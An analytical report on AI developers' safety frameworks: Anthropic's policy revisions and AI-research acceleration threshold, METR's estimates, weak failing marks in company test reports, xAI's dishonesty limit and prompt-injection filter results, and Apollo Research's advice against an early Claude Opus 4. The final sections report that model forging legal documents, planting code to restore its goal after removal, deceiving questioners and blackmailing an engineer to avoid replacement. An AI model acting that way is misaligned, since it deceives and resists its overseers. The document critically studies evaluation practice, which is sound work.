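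One of METR's objections concerned the threshold itself. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR agreed that it could not, but marked itself "uncertain" about whether this was enough to show that the risk was low. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of research, progress might still become dramatically faster.

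In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic's policy set the threshold at models that could fully automate the work of top research teams "or otherwise dramatically accelerate" it. In February Anthropic said its models fell below this threshold, but most of its argument was about full automation. The only evidence it offered about acceleration was its low-confidence impression that progress had been steady.

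Little depended on the answer in any case. Anthropic wrote that if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 lacked the ability, its risk reports would "need to be made more comprehensive".

### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Much more would have depended on the threshold under earlier versions of the policy, the first of which Anthropic published in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, that the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not keep the risk acceptable.

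Anthropic had faced complaints about the timing of an earlier change. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes a revision dated 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections, which include measures against theft of the model. After the revision, the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have, or can easily get, access to the systems that handle the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

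This exception is reasonable, since it is extremely hard to stop theft by someone whose job requires access to what they steal. But Anthropic could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard. It made the change only days before it first had to meet the standard, which gave outsiders good reason to suspect that it had adjusted the standard to match the security it already had.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Anthropic replaced the commitment to pause with its separate lists of company plans and industry recommendations, mainly because it thought that if it paused alone, it would only help less careful competitors.

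Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, defended the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he recalled that one of the original goals was to create "forcing functions", rules that would make developers work urgently on reducing risk. He had hoped that a company would hurry to prepare protections if it had declared it unsafe to train a certain kind of model without them.

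Readers of the post objected that Anthropic's staff had presented the policy as a firm promise. One commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, employees had called the policy "an explicit commitment" and invited him to hold the company to it. Another said the criticism did not apply to Karnofsky, because his statements had always been clear and consistent. The first disagreed, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

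The critics are right that Anthropic changed what it had promised. It is harder to say whether the change made anyone less safe. If Anthropic would never have paused alone, the old promise was misleading, and with the new text people at least know what to expect. But a promise to stop only pushes a company to act if the company believes it will have to stop. Removing that prospect gave Anthropic less reason to hurry, even if it would never actually have paused.

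### What twice as fast means

Anthropic also changed the threshold for automated research in the months after version 3.0. The table of contents of its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the policy changes since the previous report. The current wording is in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. Either a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic's models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the old rate. Anthropic compares the pace of progress both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI.

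The doubling meets the threshold only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it, as opposed to extra staff or computing power. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration if it continues. The threshold also applies if Anthropic expects a doubling but has not yet measured one.

Replacing every researcher is a far more demanding standard than the old one, which was replacing a junior researcher. A critic could fairly say that Anthropic raised the threshold soon after its tests stopped showing that its model was below the old one. But the rule about doubling addresses METR's objection, because AI can double the pace of progress long before it can work without people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic had replaced its simpler definitions with more specific ones. A number is also harder to reinterpret than a word like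 "dramatically", provided that people can measure it.

Anthropic says in its policy that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, explains the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and on how efficiently the developers' methods use that power. Suppose that computing power and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods had originally contributed two units, doubling the total from three to six would require five from methods, which is 2.5 times as fast. Cotra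 estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

Research takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, and the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. To make discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computing power, a company therefore needs four to nine times as much labour. The easiest discoveries come first, so this requirement keeps rising, and Cotra guesses that Anthropic's researchers would by now have to work about ten times as fast as they could without AI.

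The same model gives a rough estimate of Anthropic's position in February. The median employee in the survey thought Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. The square root of two is about 1.4, so if computing power and better methods contributed equally, overall progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast. On this estimate, Anthropic was still far below the threshold, although confusing productivity with progress would have made it seem to have reached it.

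By October, staff reported in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. That fits Cotra's figure surprisingly well, but it is weak support. METR had already warned that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up, and it treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### The August report and the figure of 1.97

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also disclosed that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release its most powerful internal model but was not slowing development in general.

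Anthropic let METR read a private version of the report, which was less definite about the factor of two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa and Zinner both report that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97.

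The public statement was therefore true, but it left out the most important fact for readers, which was how close the estimate was to two. Someone told that the speed-up is less than twofold might imagine 1.3 or 1.5. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind. METR suggested that "roughly" two would have been more informative, and it seems Anthropic would have lost only the impression that it was comfortably below its threshold.

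In the Indian state of Gujarat, a cluster of pollution readings just under the legal limit exposed lenient auditors. Anthropic's case involves a single figure just under a limit, which is not evidence of manipulation. Anthropic also gave METR the numbers that made the calculation possible, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted to hide them from everyone.

On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed what METR calls the early warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

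So Anthropic can defend its conclusion that it was still below the threshold in July. Its certain tone is harder to defend, especially since the threshold also covers acceleration that Anthropic only expects. A company whose central estimate is just under two, and whose models keep getting better at research, would normally expect to reach two before long. Anthropic did have a reason to be cautious about predicting this, because it thought the estimate was probably too high and was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up in 2025. Whether the acceleration it should have expected would meet the threshold depends largely on how far ahead it was supposed to look.

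In its spring review of the February report, METR accepted the finding about the model's ability but criticised the evidence. This time it doubted the finding itself, though it still agreed that the overall risk was low.

### METR's own estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on the same day as the review, estimated the pace of progress from internal data and interviews with staff. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

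The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

| METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Benchmark trend since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
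| Benchmark trend under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark trend when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the benchmark result look more precise than it is because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR says the figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

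These figures don't establish whether Anthropic met its threshold. Anthropic may have sustained faster progress without much help from AI than it did in the period METR used for comparison. METR accepts that progress in that period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look better. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to open-ended work.

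How much of the acceleration is due to AI also matters. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This was a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

The wording of the threshold matters. If progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have brought it to 1.8. Anthropic would still be below the threshold if the policy required AI to double progress by itself. But the policy only requires that automation plausibly expl
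ains a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% easily satisfies that.

Outsiders could not have made this estimate from released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump in progress followed by a return to the old pace. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration much more plausible. He also notes that estimates had been rising for months. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, gave a figure of at least 1.5.

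Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so METR probably had a stronger case than it could publish. The redactions also make the estimate difficult to check. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged the problem but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. According to Brinsa, he largely agreed with METR and accepted that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

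METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a large speed-up, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Cotra went further than her colleagues and concluded from their report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

### The November filings

Five days later, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. It then amended the document twice, and Zinner compared the versions.

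In the original, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for progress due to AI. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also deleted a line saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

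A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible. The system card is about one model, while the filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

There is good reason to let expectations count. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators", such as benchmark results that appear only after the research behind them is finished. If it waited for those, it might recognise the acceleration too late to prepare. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check. METR was not allowed to publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and in the filing Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when.

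Anthropic also made the announcement in an unusual place, its share prospectus. Zinner found no separate statement in the company's newsroom or on its safety policy page. Companies can face lawsuits if they hide important risks from investors, so they may be franker in a prospectus than in a voluntary report. But investors may see faster research as good news, which would make the admission easier to make than if Anthropic had to stop work as a result.

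It did not have to stop. According to Zinner, Anthropic's policy sets out several things the company plans to do at the threshold:

- record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything";
- carry out ambitious security research;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, by examining their inner workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour;
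- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined;
- report on its progress, subject to outside review.

These measures fit the danger reasonably well. Anthropic warned investors that as Claude does more of the company's work, people may lose track of processes that then become difficult to understand and control. Complete records would help with that, but the policy presents these measures only as plans.

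The charge that Anthropic moved its threshold is therefore only partly right. Anthropic did replace its standard for research ability after its tests could no longer rule that ability out. But the new standard fixed a gap that METR had identified, and Anthropic declared it met within about four months, based on expectations alone, which a company trying to put the threshold out of reach would not have done.

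The more important change was to what happens when the threshold is met. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, and it withdrew that promise less than nine months before announcing that it had met this threshold. The old policy would not necessarily have led to a pause in November 2026, because Anthropic might have shown that its safeguards were adequate, but the company would have had to make that case before continuing. Under the new policy, it could announce that it had met the threshold while saying it was still "evaluating the implications".

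## Company test reports with missing or easily met failing marks

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in 2026 that they had reached one of their own thresholds. Companies far more often report that a model stays below a threshold or poses little risk. Readers can check such a conclusion only if they know what result would have changed it, and in 2025 the leading companies mostly didn't say. xAI did, but its limit allowed a model to lie in almost half of its answers on a test, and xAI released two models that exceeded it.

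### Strong scores and reassuring conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who criticized OpenAI's framework, also reviewed the reports on dangerous abilities that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by mid-2025. He found that the models' scores often looked strong, especially in biology and hacking, and that the companies usually did not explain why such scores still indicated safety.

OpenAI gave its model o3 four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation". On the other three, it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but were not there yet. Having that ability would have meant a High rating. The conclusion may have been right, since a novice who can't do the laboratory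 work may get little from an expert's answers. But according to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI did not try to explain it. Since o3 was at expert level, it is hard to guess what score would have led to a High rating.

OpenAI's conclusion about hacking had a similar gap. The company thought its models lacked dangerous ability partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level exercises, but it did not say what score would have been sufficient. Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the web and writes reports, had solved 70% of these exercises without internet access. Many readers would call that a success at a professional level, and the label "professional-level" is the only human comparison here. OpenAI also gave a better reason, which was that its models could not complete realistic simulated attacks unless testers gave them code that solved the task.

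Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro in biology and related fields, with no human comparison. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the company believed the model was weaker than an expert or believed it was safe even if it was stronger. He accepted that the model's hacking scores were low enough to suggest it was not dangerous, but DeepMind gave no threshold for those scores either.

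Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly without explaining what they meant or which tests decided the outcome. One threshold, in a trial of how much Claude Opus 4 improved people's plans for acquiring biological weapons, may have been impossible to reach. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) noticed that people with only the internet scored 25% and that Anthropic had set the threshold at a fivefold improvement. A fivefold improvement would be a score of 125%. The scale may have gone above 100%, but Anthropic did not say so.

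Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Opus 4 despite the odd threshold. It did not apply them to Claude Sonnet 4, which it placed below the "thresholds of concern", and it repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. That comparison is weak support for the decision, because if Opus 4 was well past the danger point, a somewhat weaker model could be past it too.

### Why a saturated test cannot rule anything out

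Of the eight companies Ho and Berg looked at in June 2025, four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, roughly 40%, 50% and 80% of the biological tests were benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. Benchmarks let outsiders compare models and look at sample questions. In early 2023 models mostly scored below human experts on them, but by 2025 they had clearly overtaken the experts on most and were close to full marks.

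A high score means a company can't rule out that its model is dangerous, but it doesn't prove that the model is, since the model might just be good at tests. This happened with Anthropic's 0.6 mark for AI research. Ho and Berg therefore treat a low score as reassuring and a high score as "highly ambiguous". Once a test is saturated, all the leading models score high on it, so their results are all ambiguous.

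A saturated test also stops measuring improvement. In August 2025, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* reported that Grok 4 scored 87% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, compared with a human baseline of 61%. A year later, the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* from the same company, by then called SpaceXAI, reported 90%. The three-point gain may understate how much biology the company's models learned in that year.

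In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered one set of biology questions valid for ruling out an ability. Stein-Perlman noticed that Anthropic used the same questions in its later Claude 4 report without repeating the warning.

A test can stop being useful for ruling out an ability well before models reach full marks. The hardest of the common biology benchmarks tests whether models can solve problems in virology experiments. Virologists with internet access score 22.1% on average, even in their own specialities. Grok 4 scored 60%, which is well short of full marks but far too high to show that the model can't give expert help. xAI did not claim otherwise. It called biology its "area of highest concern" and rated the overall risk as low only after adding filters to block dangerous requests.

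High scores don't prove that a model is dangerous, either. Ho and Berg pointed out that the tests mostly left out the manual skills and laboratory access a real attacker would need. They did not think existing tests were strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they thought the danger plausible enough to largely justify Anthropic's precautions for Opus 4.

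### How weak testing lowers a score

Even a well-chosen failing mark is of little use if testers underestimate what the model can do. Drawing out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation, takes good instructions, suitable tools and enough attempts. If testers do it badly, the model scores lower and is more likely to pass.

The number of attempts a model is allowed can by itself greatly change its score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then later recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A model that solves a task one time in five will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time. Users can often see which attempt worked and discard the rest, so a score based on one attempt understates how useful the model would be to them. Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts on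 its AI research tasks, but by 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI were allowing one.

The tools and instructions a model is given also affect its score. On part of another test of AI research, one version of Claude Sonnet scored 0.21 in Anthropic's testing and the next version scored 0.24. METR had already got 0.51 from the older version. Anthropic cautioned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. Still, the gap between the two testers' scores for the older version was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two versions, so an assessor who relied on Anthropic's figures could easily have missed an ability that the older model already had.

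A third problem is that a test understates what a model knows when testers count its refusals of dangerous requests as wrong answers. A model that knows 80% of the answers but refuses half the questions would score about 40%, yet anyone who got past the refusals could get the full 80%. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, therefore argue that companies should test models both before and after adding safeguards. They found that most companies reported only one or the other.

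Their small experiment shows why both are necessary. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests, so they looked about equally safe judged by refusals alone. But o1 answered 70–75% of the underlying chemistry questions correctly, compared with about 45% for Gemini, so it would be considerably more helpful to someone who got past the refusals.

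This can all happen without bad faith. Drawing out a model's full abilities takes time and computing power, and a tester who stops early also gets the more convenient answer. A safety framework could counteract this by requiring thorough testing, but in December 2025 METR found a stated intention to test models' full abilities in only seven of the twelve frameworks it compared, and xAI's was not among them.

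### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI had done something that most of its competitors had not, which was to publish numerical conditions for release. In its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) set a limit of "less than 1 out of 2" for a model's dishonesty rate on MASK, a public benchmark of 1,000 questions. Testers put the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie, ask separately what it believes, and compare the answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it.

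The Grok 4 card has the same date as the framework, so xAI probably knew that model's score when it published the limit. xAI reported on three more models that year, in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

| Date of card | Model | Dishonesty rate (limit: below 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Grok 4 | 43% |
| 26 August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% |
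| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% |
| 19 September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% |

Four of the six rates are between one and seven points below xAI's limit, and the other two are 13 and 22 points over it. xAI probably did not adjust its models or its tests to get the four narrow passes, because a company managing its results would be unlikely to publish two rates so far over its own limit.

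Grok Code Fast 1 broke the rule six days after the date on the framework, and xAI released it anyway. xAI explained that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for programming and it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. This is a sensible point about risk, but the framework has no exemption for programming models. xAI also wrote in the same model card that it ran most of its usual tests because people could use the model for general chat.

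xAI knew of a simple partial remedy for Grok 4 Fast. Adding a short instruction to be truthful lowered the rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without reasoning, which was still above the limit. xAI left the instruction out of the version it deployed and recommended it to developers who particularly needed truthful answers. xAI did not mention the limit in either card and rated the overall risk as low in both.

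Grok 4.1 met xAI's limit for dishonesty, but so narrowly that the result is uncertain. Treating the 1,000 questions as a random sample gives the measured rate of 49% a margin of error of about three points either way. The model was also less honest than Grok 4, and its score for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, rose from 7% to around 20%. xAI had no limit for sycophancy, and its limit for dishonesty was high enough that a model could get noticeably worse and still pass.

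A lower limit on the same test probably wouldn't have helped much either. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from September 2025, MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". A model that repeats a falsehood because its instructions push it to is a different problem from one that deceives its developers to pursue its own goals. xAI deserves some credit for publishing a number, because otherwise outsiders could not have seen that it broke its own rule.

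### The case against fixed marks

Companies have good reasons to be wary of numbers like xAI's. There is no agreed way to convert a test score into a probability of real harm. Anthropic admitted in its Claude 4 report that it was "not sure" how the help it measured in trials would translate to the real world, and said it was funding longer studies. Ho and Berg warn that even laboratory trials could exaggerate the danger if researchers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it if the trials are much shorter than a real attempt.

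Under these conditions, a precise threshold may be little more than a guess. In the framework METR reviewed, Microsoft preferred to describe its risk levels in words, to allow "flexibility" while the science is young. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft still expected to revise its approach significantly as testing improved. An expert who reads a model's answers can also notice things a score does not show, such as correct advice that no novice could follow. Some details of biological tests could help an attacker, though Ho and Berg doubt that this explains why companies leave out information such as the range of possible scores.

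These are good arguments against letting a single number decide a release, but a company could still say beforehand what evidence would change its mind, which is mainly what Stein-Perlman asked for. For instance, OpenAI could have written that it would assume o3 was dangerous if novices using it completed a certain laboratory task. This would not have required OpenAI to claim to know how likely an attack would then be.

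A better response to ambiguous scores is to add safeguards whenever the company can't rule out an ability. Anthropic did this with Opus 4, and OpenAI tightened its controls when it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. The company then doesn't have to know exactly where the danger begins, but it still needs a failing mark to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

xAI had one of these too, the 1-in-20 limit on restricted biology and chemistry questions. In November 2025 its filter for Grok 4.1 missed 3% of the biology requests and none of the chemistry requests. When testers used prompt injection, adding text intended to trick the filter, it missed 20% and 12%. The model itself might have refused some of those requests. But xAI had not said whether the limit applied under attack, so the same filter could pass or fail depending on how one read the rule.

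### The 2026 reports

By 2026 the two largest developers were publishing more of their failing marks. Anthropic published its failing mark for AI research alongside Opus 4.6's score in February. OpenAI did the same for Astra's four biology tests in September, though its earlier o3 report had included nothing comparable.

xAI moved in the opposite direction. xAI (2025) kept both numerical limits in the version of its framework dated 30 December 2025, although two models had by then exceeded the one on dishonesty. xAI (2026) removed both from the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. The company now promises to proceed with a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable". It decides this by reviewing "risk tiers" for each type of danger and making "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It doesn't say what the tiers are. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI,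 which xAI cites in the framework, asks companies to define tiers that are measurable, so xAI may have numbers that it has not published.

xAI's standard for hacking had already become more lenient. In 2025 the company argued that its models were safe enough because they were well below human professionals. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) argued instead that the model did not exceed "the current frontier of capabilities" and so did not substantially increase the risk. Like OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals, this standard depends on what competitors do, so every company's models could become steadily more dangerous without any of them failing.

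The same card shows that a result can matter little when the test has no failing mark. In one test, attackers tried to hijack a model by planting instructions in the material it read. They succeeded at most 5% of the time against Grok 4.1 and 33% of the time against Grok 4.20. xAI used identical words in both models' cards, writing that its safety training could "greatly improve the adversarial robustness of our system".

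Grok 4.6 followed in August, a month after xAI became SpaceXAI, as SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported. Its card describes some good practice. SpaceXAI tested the model's hacking ability without safeguards and let outside evaluators do the same. It also compared models on 29 AI development tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused two, and SpaceXAI sensibly left them out of Sol's score. Counting them as failures would have lowered the score from 52.1% to about 48.5%.

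In the biology section, SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.6 "scores below the FAIF safety thresholds", meaning those in its framework. It listed the virology benchmark among the tests these thresholds cover. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on that benchmark, about three times the experts' average. A year earlier, xAI had treated a score of 60% on the text-only questions as evidence of superhuman ability and a reason for extra filters. The June framework gives no numerical threshold for this test or any other, so readers can't check whether 67.4% is below the threshold, or by how much.

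SpaceXAI has also changed its honesty test. xAI had reported a dishonesty rate of 27% for Grok 4.20 on a "modified version" of MASK, without explaining the modification. For Grok 4.5 and 4.6, SpaceXAI used a version that no longer counts a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The correction is reasonable, and it suggests that some of the "lies" behind the high rates of 2025 may have been harmless. On the new version, the dishonesty rate nearly tripled, from 0.67% for Grok 4.5 to 1.90% for Grok 4.6, but SpaceXAI gave no limit beside the results to show whether the increase mattered.

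## Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early Claude Opus 4

Companies rarely state in advance what result would count as a failure, but an outside tester can still reach a failing verdict. In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Apollo advised against deploying it. Anthropic released a later version on 22 May and published the advice in the accompanying *System Card* (2025).

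### What Apollo found

Apollo tested a snapshot, a copy of the model saved during training. To check for blind spots in its own assessment, Anthropic asked Apollo to test whether the model was able and inclined to carry out sabotage. Apollo's tests look for in-context scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it to pursue a goal that usually comes from its instructions.

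Apollo described its seven tasks in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025). In the version with the most pressure, Apollo gave the model a goal, such as spreading renewable energy, and told it that nothing else mattered. In a milder version, Apollo only stated the goal, and for one task it also tried giving no goal.

The early Opus 4 used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes kept deceiving when questioned. In one run, set at a fictional farming company, it tried to protect its preferred animal-welfare policy by writing a fake legal commitment, with made-up signatures from regulators, and a matching press release. It also wrote programs to restore the policy after the model was removed. Apollo thought the plan would probably have failed even in such a simple simulation, because the model made mistakes setting it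 up.

Apollo found that this version schemed "at such high rates that we advise against deploying this model" inside Anthropic or outside, though it did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Under strong pressure, the model schemed much more often than earlier models did, and under mild pressure it still schemed at least occasionally on almost every test. Apollo was comparing it with models it had already tested rather than with a fixed limit.

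### What Anthropic repaired, and who checked

Anthropic replied that the findings largely matched its own. It blamed them mostly on the model being far too willing to obey harmful system prompts, a problem it had not yet fixed. A system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions to the model, and early versions given a harmful one would plan terrorist attacks or search for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It put the data back and, because it did not think the omission was the only cause, made several other changes to the training.

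Anthropic then repaired this fault and retested for it, although it ran the tests itself. In some tests, a system prompt told the model to deceive an app's users, for instance by helping to sell them sham medical products. Early versions complied almost every time, while the final version complied about as rarely as previous Claude models.

There was less evidence about scheming. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, but based on similar scenarios in its own automated audits, it believed the model's behaviour was "now roughly in line with other deployed models". The company thus decided by itself, using different tests, that an outsider's objection no longer applied. A commenter on *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" to hire Apollo, get this advice and not hire it again for the final tests, but thought it far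 worse that other companies did not admit such risks at all.

Anthropic had other evidence in favour of release. Its staff spent at least 20 hours reading transcripts from several versions and found no sign that any of them had coherent hidden goals. When the final model misbehaved, it nearly always did so openly. It still tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs of one scenario, but Anthropic had designed that scenario so that the model's only other option was to accept being replaced. Anthropic judged that the final model was about as likely to misbehave as its predecessors and that the problems did not amount to "a major new risk". It reached this overall judgement in what it called a pilot assessment, without comparing the results to a threshold set beforehand.

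Apollo eventually tested the released model and, with Anthropic's permission, published a comparison with the early version on 19 June, four weeks after the release. When the instructions applied little or no pressure, the released version schemed about half as often as the early one, but still more often than any of the Claude Sonnet models. When the instructions applied strong pressure, Apollo found no significant change, with the released version doing better on four tasks and worse on three. Anthropic's belief that the model was in line with others was therefore too optimistic if "others" means its own Sonnet models.

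The results also don't fully fit Anthropic's diagnosis. If obedience to system prompts had been the main cause, the fix should have helped most where the prompt was most forceful, but it made no clear difference there. This may be because Anthropic had trained the model to resist harmful instructions, and an instruction to promote renewable energy does not look harmful.

### Whether the advice worked

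Apollo Research was unsure whether its advice had been right or "overly cautious". It had not known how Anthropic had trained the model or which safeguards it would have, and it found real behaviour hard to predict from such artificial tests. It described the advice as a soft recommendation not to deploy the snapshot before further investigation and safety training. Because some readers had misunderstood the advice, Apollo also reworded it, warning that ordinary users would probably encounter deception and asking for both steps before any deployment.

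The new wording would have been more useful to Anthropic because it specified what to do. It would also have been easier to satisfy, since a company can investigate, train the model further and truthfully report that it followed the advice, even if the scheming continues. An objection to the rate of scheming remains until somebody measures the rate again.

The public learned of the advice only when Anthropic released the model, so outsiders could not use it to argue for a delay. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported the advice the next day, drawing on the 120-page system card. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criticism in Apollo's own words.

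Apollo's advice was a failing verdict, and Anthropic never released that version. But Apollo had no power to block a release, and Anthropic had already noticed much of the same behaviour, so it would probably have kept working on the model anyway. The advice may have made that work more urgent, though neither organisation has said so. Apollo also advised against using the snapshot inside the company, and Anthropic did not say in its reply whether staff had stopped using it.

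Apollo's advice was useful because it reported a fault, and its publication let outsiders judge whether Anthropic had fixed it. But it was a weak check on the release because it applied to an early version, not the model that Anthropic sold. To provide a stronger check, Apollo would have had to test the final version before the 22 May release and say whether it still objected.

### No verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

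Early in 2026 Apollo tested another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, and reached no verdict. It received one early version on 24 January and another two days later. According to a summary that Apollo co-wrote for the model's system card, which Anthropic published in February, preliminary tests found no "egregious misalignment", but the model often remarked that it was in a test. Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial, time-consuming further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. The summary includes a warning not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

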